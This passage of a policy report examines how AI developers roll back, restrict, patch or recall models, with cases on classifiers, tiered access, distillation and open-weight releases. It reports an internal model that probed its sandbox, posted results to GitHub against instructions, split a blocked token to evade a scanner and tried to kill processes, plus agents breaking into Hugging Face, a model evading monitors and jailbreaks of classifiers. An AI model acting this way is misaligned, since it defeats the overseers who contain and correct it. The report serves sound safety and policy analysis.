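Evaluators would also have to consider how well the remaining safeguards work. A bypass by definition gets past at least one safeguard, but classifiers may still block most of a new scaffold's requests. If the developer released the model with only light safeguards because it seemed harmless, attackers may be able to use the new capability immediately. A capability finding can therefore be more urgent than a bypass of a heavily protected model. It can also be harder to fix, since a classifier may hide a capability but doesn't remove it. Under Anthropic's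 draft, evaluators can already raise a score when a fix will take a long time.

The four factors also leave out how sure the evaluators are. A bypass either produces the forbidden output or it doesn't, and others can repeat it. Capability scores are noisier, so a model that scores 55 may not have crossed a threshold of 50. To account for this, evaluators could give each severity score a range. A regulator could order a short, narrow restriction if the top of the range looked dangerous. It would withdraw the model for longer only if the bottom also looked dangerous and no narrower measure would contain the danger. An evaluator who wanted a longer withdrawal would then have to run more tests to narrow the range.

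## Do restriction, rollback and patching work in use?

Developers often restrict, roll back or patch their models, but rarely because a model already in public use proved more capable than they had thought. The best-documented cases involve bad behaviour, a model that only the developer's staff could use, or limits the developer set before release. These cases are good evidence of how quickly a developer can act, but weaker evidence of whether the action would contain a newly discovered capability.

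| Tool | Case | Trigger | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model flattered its users | Two days to recognise the fault, two more to finish the rollback | Everyone got the previous version back |
| Restriction, then restored access | An internal OpenAI model, 2026 | The model got out of its test environment | Not published | Limited access resumed, with no serious repeat reported |
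| Tiered access | GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out critical capability | 27 days from warning to release | Public release, with advanced hacking help for a few testers |
| Safeguards as a precaution | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic was unsure whether the model needed them | None | Safeguards in place on release day |
| Patch | Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, August 2026 | It blocked too many harmless requests | 59 days after release | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted |

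### Returning to an earlier version

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. This was a fault in the model's behaviour, and the update had not revealed any dangerous new capability.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

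The fault was obvious by Sunday. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The change quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

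The rollback worked, but the fault was unusually easy to notice. Millions of people talk to ChatGPT, and many of them complain if it starts flattering them too much. If an update makes a model better at writing exploits, most users will never notice, and attackers who notice have no reason to report it.

OpenAI also knew that the previous version did not have the fault, because the update had introduced it. But an older version may well share a dangerous capability. Each major GPT-4o update involved new post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow main training. Two versions built on the same main training will often contain much the same knowledge of software flaws. If the scaffold in the earlier hacking example, which took a model from 30 to 55 against a threshold of 50, also took the previous version from 28 to 52, rolling back would achieve almost nothing.

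A rollback can also remove newer protections. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Rolling back to GPT-5.6 Sol would give attackers a less capable model, but one that refuses fewer of these requests. Classifiers outside the model could block some of the requests it doesn't refuse, so a developer that rolls back should keep its newest classifiers running.

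### Pausing a model and restoring access

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model used only inside the company had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work by itself for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this persistence caused trouble.

In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the public contest on which OpenAI based the test asks entrants to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split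 the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran.

OpenAI paused the model's use. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that can stop the work. The monitor reads the whole course of a task, whereas older controls checked one action at a time.

Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. At least one seems more serious than that. The model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on a shared machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Still, several weeks after staff regained limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

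Rerunning old failures is a sensible check, but OpenAI gives no counts and says the model did not always repeat the original behavior. A rerun without a failure may therefore mean that the safeguard worked or that the model did not attempt the same behavior that time. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by running each task many times with and without the safeguards.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that a day after describing this repair, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The company had improved its monitoring of one model's everyday use but had not prevented a worse escape from a different test environment.

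The pause also came too late to take back what the model had posted. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but six later record-setting entries in the contest cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The entry was a harmless training method, but attackers could have used a working exploit in the same way.

OpenAI deserves credit for pausing the model when no law required it to and when doing so came, as one employee put it, "at expense to internal acceleration". But Transformer points out that at least ten weeks passed before the public learned of the GitHub incident. The pause was also much easier than withdrawing a product, because no paying customers lost anything.

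### Giving some users more than others

OpenAI tried to release Astra while keeping the model's most dangerous skill from most users. After its warning of 7 August 2026, the company spent several weeks strengthening its protections, then began the release on 3 September. A small group of testers got Astra's help with advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this to Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a version that refuses more requests.

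Similar restrictions on earlier models also hindered defenders. Many had been getting refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and about 2% through Daybreak Blue, so defenders who passed the identity checks and signed the user agreement gained almost nothing for these requests. An older specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%.

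Some of that is probably deliberate, because OpenAI reserves exploit development and penetration testing for a more permissive tier, Daybreak Red. Nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a version trained for security research, available first to select Daybreak Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that API requests must come from approved networks by default, which makes a stolen customer key harder to use.

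OpenAI says the new model helped build exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Few outsiders have verified this. If it is true, each week of restricted access leaves defenders with flaws they could have used the model to find and fix.

The Astra case shows that a developer can give users different levels of access to the same model's capabilities. But OpenAI set the tiers before release, so it never had to take the capability away from customers whose businesses depended on it. It also hasn't published figures on how often attackers obtain a vetted account or get past the public safeguards.

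### Safeguards before anyone knows they are needed

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of stronger protections. For Claude Opus 4, they were mainly meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing its weights. When Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company applied them anyway, and might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold for needing them.

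Anthropic could apply its AI Safety Level 3 protections on release day because it had begun work on them when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Starting early is the easiest way to save most of the two weeks that the earlier timetable allowed for adding safeguards after a worrying test.

Safeguards prepared in advance help only with the dangers they cover. Anthropic designed Opus 4's safeguards to block long, detailed help with weapons and the universal jailbreaks that would unlock it, but not narrower jailbreaks or requests for single facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. If a new scaffold had made Opus 4 dangerous at hacking, Anthropic would have needed new classifiers.

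ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For example, if the weights take up one terabyte and outgoing traffic can't exceed 100 megabits a second, copying them takes about 22 hours, which gives staff a chance to notice.

Nobody knows how much harm these protections prevented, because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give an attacker much help. But a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary only uses some computing and blocks some requests, so adding one requires much less evidence than withdrawing a model.

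### How well classifiers hold up

In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers published tests of an early version of these classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic described a new design that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about 1% more compute.

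Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A cheap check covers every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the cheap check adds $c_1$ to the cost of running the model, the expensive one adds $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of exchanges reaches it, the total is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

As an invented example, if the first check adds 0.5% to the compute for every exchange, and the better second check adds 25% for the 2% of exchanges that reach it, the two add 1% overall. But an attack that the first check doesn't flag never reaches the second.

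Monitoring agents is harder. OpenAI uses monitoring tools to check all of Astra's work for signs that the model is exceeding its authority, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost". These monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. In ordinary tests, it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, monitors that work on the current model may miss more of a later model's actions.

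Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how long a typical fix lasts before somebody gets round it. The available evidence suggests that experts who keep trying tend to find a way past the safeguards. When Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of its classifiers in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels in about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. AISI's testers later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

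FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's later changes may have helped, though the two groups used different methods. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier tests on Astra. This is a good way to keep old bypasses from returning, but it can't measure how many remain undiscovered.

### Why a patch can miss the capability behind it

A patch to a classifier leaves the model's weights alone, so the model can still do the dangerous thing if a request gets through. Let $R$ be all the requests that would draw out the capability, $B$ those that the safeguards already block, and $P$ those that the patch adds. Attackers can still use

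$$R \setminus (B \cup P),$$

which means everything in $R$ that is in neither $B$ nor $P$.

Suppose 50 different techniques get exploit code out of a model. A researcher reports one, and the developer trains a classifier that blocks it along with 29 similar ones. Even this good patch leaves 20 techniques working. An attacker who knows all 50 and tries them in random order needs an average of 51/21, or about 2.4, attempts to find one that works, up from one before the patch. The patch helps more if failed attempts also alert the developer, who can then close the attacker's account.

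A developer can easily report a high success rate for such a patch. For example, Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its fix to Fable 5's hacking safeguards covers only one technique in $R$, the one Amazon had reported. A more useful test would give the patched model to new testers and measure how long they take to get the same capability by any method.

Blocking a whole subject covers more techniques, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it also blocks a lot of harmless work. Anthropic blocked biology this way when it launched Fable 5, then later narrowed the block. Users can now ask the model about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable Opus 5.

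The 85% fall in rerouting helps those users, but it doesn't show that the safeguard is as strong as before. The classifier could have produced that fall by becoming more precise or merely more lenient. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful requests and to research with both good and bad uses, but it didn't give attack success rates from before and after the change.

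The rules can also change along with the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the successor's hacking safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that reduction comes from letting users search for software flaws, which Anthropic used to block, though it still blocks exploit development. The change may be sensible, but it means the reduction isn't purely a gain in accuracy.

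OpenAI similarly started with cautious controls on its long-running internal model, then adjusted them to interrupt less work. Users notice when a safeguard blocks harmless requests, and they press the developer to loosen it. Hardly anyone complains about dangerous requests that get through, so the developer has to look for those.

### What customers, rivals and users do

Restrictions can break customers' products. If Astra's monitor flags possible unauthorised activity, someone using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A company that left an agent moving its records overnight could find only half of them moved in the morning. OpenAI warns that its checks may sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

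The developer also loses sales. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so limiting Astra's hacking abilities restricts one of the products it most wants to sell. That makes the restraint more impressive, but it also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to widen access before the evidence supports doing so.

Some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the guardrails from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is fair where open models can already do the same work, because the restriction then stops defenders who follow the rules and hardly affects anyone else. It is much weaker for skills that only the newest closed models have. A developer could regularly test the best open model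 on the tasks it blocks and reconsider the restrictions on any that the open model completes just as well.

Users may also resist losing a model they like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around the old model, and others treated it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI let paying customers choose GPT-4o again. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

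OpenAI had not found a dangerous capability that it could cite in answer to those complaints. Users might accept losing a model more readily if the company explained that the model could help attackers, but most would have seen no sign of this in their own conversations and would have to take the company's word for it. Users' affection for a model is also a poor guide to its safety, since people in the trial of the April 2025 update liked the sycophantic version. A developer with a dangerous model can't wait six months for users to move on, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o, which is one more reason to prefer a narrower restriction where that is enough.

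## How reversible are closed and open deployments in fact?

A developer can refuse further requests to a model it hosts, but not to one whose weights it has published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the options to monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model as "lost permanently" after an open release. However, some of what a hosted model produces can't be recalled either, and a developer can take steps before publishing weights that make a later recall less necessary.

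### What escapes from a hosted model

Banning an account stops the model from giving it further help, but the user keeps any answers they have already saved, such as a laboratory protocol or a working exploit. In autumn 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reports that the company banned and reported accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

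Banned users can also regain access by buying stolen accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, describes underground markets that sell stolen access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. These markets make it much harder to restrict particular users, but requests from a stolen account still go to the developer's servers, so a model rollback or a tighter classifier applies to them too.

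If a closed model's weights are stolen, the developer can't switch off the copy, just as it can't after an open release, because the thief can run the model without the developer's servers. The thief might keep the copy private, in which case fewer people would have it than after an open release. A theft might stay secret for a long time, so a lack of public cases wouldn't show that none had happened.

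The risk grows with the number of places that hold the weights. A developer that shares them with a cloud partner relies on the partner's security as well as its own. LB.ua adds that large companies increasingly want customised models on their own servers, which will need careful protection. If one of those models comes from a closed developer, withdrawing it also depends on the customer.

### Rivals that learn from the outputs

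A rival can also use a hosted model's answers to train its own model, a technique called *distillation*. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 accounts. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so a limit on each customer's requests might not have caught them.

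In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The companies allegedly sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and resellers that hide who the customer is. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

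Z.ai is one of the six. By mid-2026 it had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). In August it published the weights of GLM-5.3. If the agencies are right, some of that model's capabilities may have come from hosted models, and nobody can now recall the weights. But the agencies represent one side in a trade rivalry, and their account doesn't show that GLM-5.3 learned its hacking skills this way.

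Distillation doesn't necessarily copy everything. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House official Michael Kratsios warned only that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged about 76% and that Kimi K3 could not achieve the hardest levels of exploit. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which is plausible because a classifier that blocks exploit code also keeps it out of a rival's training data.

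Some responses to distillation are possible only when the developer hosts the model. The agencies suggest varying the answers that suspected distillers receive, or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them. But these measures could interfere with reassessment. Help Net Security's warning signs include use without human pauses and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. An outside evaluator running thousands of automated tests would look much the same, and might unknowingly test the weaker model and report that the stronger one was safe. Developers that use these defences should therefore exempt evaluators they have identified.

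### How long a withdrawal keeps a capability away

Switching off a model doesn't stop other developers from building an equally capable one. If an open model reaches the same level four months later, switching off the first model keeps the capability from attackers for at most four months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones using an index that combines many benchmarks. It finds when a closed model first scored as well as today's best open one. AISI compares models only on hacking. In its July study, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) relied on other groups' data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives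 newer estimates for particular skills.

| Source and date | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| AISI, December 2025 | General capability, from external data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | About 7 months |
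| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show that the gap in hacking ability widened between July and October. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that evaluations may overstate the gap, because evaluators often reach open models through hosting companies, and a poorly run copy may score below the original. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly. None of the estimates in the table measures help with biological weapons.

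These figures also measure only how long open models took to match past closed models. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier while the best closed model was still well ahead of both. In Epoch's May estimate, the average gap of four months similarly corresponded to eight index points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the more than eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After a sudden advance, open models may take longer to catch up than the usual lag suggests.

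AISI gave this warning about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose hacking results in April were among the largest jumps it had seen. In August, the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's exploit results, so on that measure open models took less than five months to almost catch up, even after an unusually large advance.

The lag matters most when a developer discovers a capability late. Write $L$ for the time an open model takes to match a closed one, and $a$ for the closed model's age when its developer withdraws it. The withdrawal keeps the capability from attackers for about

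$$\max(0,\ L-a).$$

In the earlier hacking example, outsiders published the scaffold four months after release. A developer that noticed it within a week could finish testing the model and be ready to act about seven weeks after publication, when the model was 5.6 months old. If $L$ is seven months, withdrawing the model then would deny attackers the capability for about six weeks. If $L$ is four months, an open model would already have caught up. A developer that waited for its next scheduled test would act 8.4 months after release on average, which is too late in both cases.

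This assumes that the model was at the frontier when it came out and that the scaffold works equally well with the open model. If both hold, a quick response can still give defenders several weeks to fix their software, but they have to get the fixes to users quickly. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

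### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that can't recall a model can try to ensure that there is less in it for anyone to find. Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing biology text from the training data would do this. (Kyle O'Brien is not the O'Brien who wrote *Deployment corrections*.)

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

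The team then asked questions about harmless topics that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The team also tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this as models with the best protections added after training.

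That is a strong result for a small model, but 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless datasets and tests they borrowed cost their makers over $200,000.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A second protection helped with this, but no defence withstood the team's strongest combination of attacks. A new scaffold that searches the web could therefore restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed, although a person with the same search tool might find the information without the model.

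The team suggests that the developer of a hosted model could use filtering to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and put that knowledge in a database that only trusted users can reach. If the knowledge later proved more dangerous than expected, the developer could close the database and keep the rest of the service running.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, the open models it published in August 2025, is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets when training them. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. But halving is a much weaker measure than removal, because a fact that appears in 20 documents would still appear in about ten.

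Filtering would probably also work less well against hacking than against biological weapons. A model trained without papers on dangerous viruses can still be useful, but the knowledge that helps it attack software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

### Protections that resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove from models that already have dangerous knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards. The paper described this method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks it considered, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was tractable.

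Later tests were much less favourable. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which the method resisted further training poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own comparison, partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate to use. They also report that attackers could consistently undo existing methods of this kind within several hundred training steps.

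The 2024 method passed its inventors' tests, but those tests covered only the attacks they had thought to try. A developer that publishes weights relying on such a protection can't add a better one when somebody finds a new attack.

### Testing the worst case before publication

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained its own dangerous versions to see what an attacker might achieve by modifying the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could bring the larger model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

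For the tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version of the model as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking. Neither version refused dangerous requests.

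The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. In tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model.

Extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability, and the company published the weights.

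A test like this can show that a low score isn't just the result of refusals, and it gives good evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the methods and money available that month. A single version crossing the threshold would have defeated OpenAI's inability argument. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because OpenAI gave those models no extra training and so probably underestimated them.

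Even a thorough test covers only the methods that testers try. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that they used simple scaffolds, and that restoring the filtered biology text might have raised the scores. Testers could address all three limitations with more work, but they can't test a scaffold that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose the company in the hacking example had run a worst-case test and raised its model's score from 30 to 38. It would have published the weights with 12 points to spare. If the scaffold that appeared four months later also added 25 points to the specially trained version, that version would score 63. The two gains might overlap, so the real score could be lower, but the company couldn't tell from the earlier test by how much. Computing also gets cheaper, so more people can afford an attack that once cost $1 million.

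A released model can also matter less over time as better open models appear. By April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on Epoch's index, against 141 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so most attackers who wanted a capable open model would have had little reason to choose OpenAI's. Copies of gpt-oss still exist, but recalling them would achieve much less than in 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn, however, that a series of releases could gradually push open models to dangerous levels even if each one adds little.

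### Differences of kind and of degree

| What a developer might want to do | Hosted model | Published weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or stop the model for every user | Yes, if the developer and its partners hold every copy | No | Kind |
| See who is misusing it | Partly; resellers and stolen accounts hide some users | Partly, through hosting companies that cooperate | Degree |
| Keep the capability from attackers | Often for a few months at most | No, once attackers can download the model | Degree |
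| Take back saved answers, exploits and training data | No | No | None |

Closed and open deployments differ in kind because the developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it for all users at once. The developer keeps that power if accounts are stolen, but would lose it if the weights were stolen. Filtering and worst-case tests don't give the developer of an open model the same power, but they can make it less likely that the developer will need it.

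The value of being able to switch off a hosted model depends on how far ahead of open models it is. If it can do something dangerous that no open model can, switching it off may protect people for several months. Publishing the model would permanently remove that option.

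## Do product recall rules fit AI models?

A vehicle recall needs a defect, a list of owners and a repair. An AI model that proves better at hacking than its developer thought may have no defect in the usual sense, and some of its users will not want it repaired. But a developer that hosts the model can change it for everyone in an afternoon.

### Whether an unexpected capability is a defect

In the hacking example, an outside group's scaffold raised a model's score from 30 to 55, which a customer who tests company networks for a living would consider an improvement.

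American product liability law, under which injured people sue manufacturers, recognises three kinds of defect. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists them as departures from the normal manufacturing process, bad design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The developer built this model as intended, so the model has no manufacturing defect. The warnings may be inadequate if the developer told customers that the model could not do these tasks. A common test for a design defect is whether the maker could have used a safer design that was practical and affordable. Here the safer design might be the same model with hacking requests rerouted to a weaker one.

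*Operational Agency* (2026) connects that test to a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a maker is careless if

$$B < P L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm and $L$ the loss. In the earlier invented figures, rerouting cost users $20 million a month and an attack would cost $50 billion. Suppose a careful developer would have put the monthly chance of an attack at 0.01% before the scaffold existed. Then $PL$ was $5 million, and it was reasonable not to reroute. If the scaffold raises the chance to 1%, $PL$ becomes $500 million and the same choice is careless, although nobody has touched the model.

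But courts judge a product as it was when it was sold or distributed. A developer that hosts a model supplies it again with every request, so a victim could argue that each request after the scaffold came out was a new sale. A developer that published the weights distributed its own copy before the scaffold existed. On that reading, the law is more lenient toward the developer that published the weights, even though that developer can do less about the problem.

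Other definitions of a defect do not cover the capability gain. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* would treat a defect as a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations, and this model has not frustrated any. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, wants courts to recognise a malfunction when a model behaves much like a criminal or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. This test fits OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face without being told to, better than it fits a model that writes an exploit on request.

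*Operational Agency* more usefully argues that easily circumvented safeguards are an unreasonable design choice when sturdier ones were feasible. A regulator could then demand better protection without calling the hacking ability itself a defect. NHTSA took much the same approach to Tesla's Autopilot, where it found the defect in the controls against misuse.

There is also a precedent for withdrawing a product that still works for its lawful users. By 2017, people who abused the opioid painkiller Opana ER had shifted from snorting it to injecting it, and the FDA judged that the drug's risks now outweighed its benefits. In June it asked the manufacturer, Endo, to stop selling the drug, and Endo agreed the next month.

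Courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. Berbari and Laws, two American lawyers, describe a 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot app could be a product for claims about its design but not for claims about its content. Exploit code looks like content, so the victim of a hack might have to sue over design flaws such as weak classifiers or missing identity checks. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would declare frontier models to be products and list factors for judging them defective. A recall law could avoid these disputes by naming the models it covers and dropping the word "defect". The FDA can end a drug's approval because the drug is "not shown to be safe", a standard that fits a failed inability argument much better than "defect" does.

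### Danger to strangers

Product law has protected bystanders for about a century. In the 19th century, people could generally sue only a seller they had a contract with. *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that limit, and afterwards even a pedestrian could sue a carmaker, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

The bigger difference is that a driver has every reason to get bad brakes fixed, while an attacker wants the dangerous model left as it is. Even drivers leave more than a third of recalled cars unrepaired for over a year. Companies' incentives differ too. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, notes that almost all drug recalls are voluntary because a company that keeps selling a dangerous drug risks its reputation and finances. It warns that AI developers may benefit from keeping unsafe models in service, since the public would bear most of the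 harm.

Emissions recalls are a closer match, because a dirty engine mainly harms people other than its owner. After regulators found that Volkswagen had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, a 2016 US settlement required the company to buy back or modify at least 85% of one large group of them. Volkswagen needed owners' cooperation and had to pay them to take part. Developers of open models would also need their users' cooperation, but developers of closed models wouldn't, because they host the models themselves.

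### Finding users and proving the danger

A car can be traced to its registered owner by its identification number, but an API key identifies only the developer's direct customer, which may be an app company with a million users of its own. That company would have to pass a recall notice on to its users, as carmakers do when one supplier's faulty air bags turn up in many makes of car. Not knowing who the users are is less of a problem for containing the danger, since the developer can patch the model anyway, than for working out who has already misused it.

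Vehicle and drug regulators collect reports of injuries, but they can act before anyone is hurt. Some American proposals for AI depend more heavily on harm or misbehaviour in use. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model after a "covered incident". According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, these incidents include unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and certain losses of control, such as a model hiding its capabilities from monitors. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the incident must also occur outside red-teaming and other structured testing. A test score of 55 would therefore not count, even if it showed that the model was dangerous.

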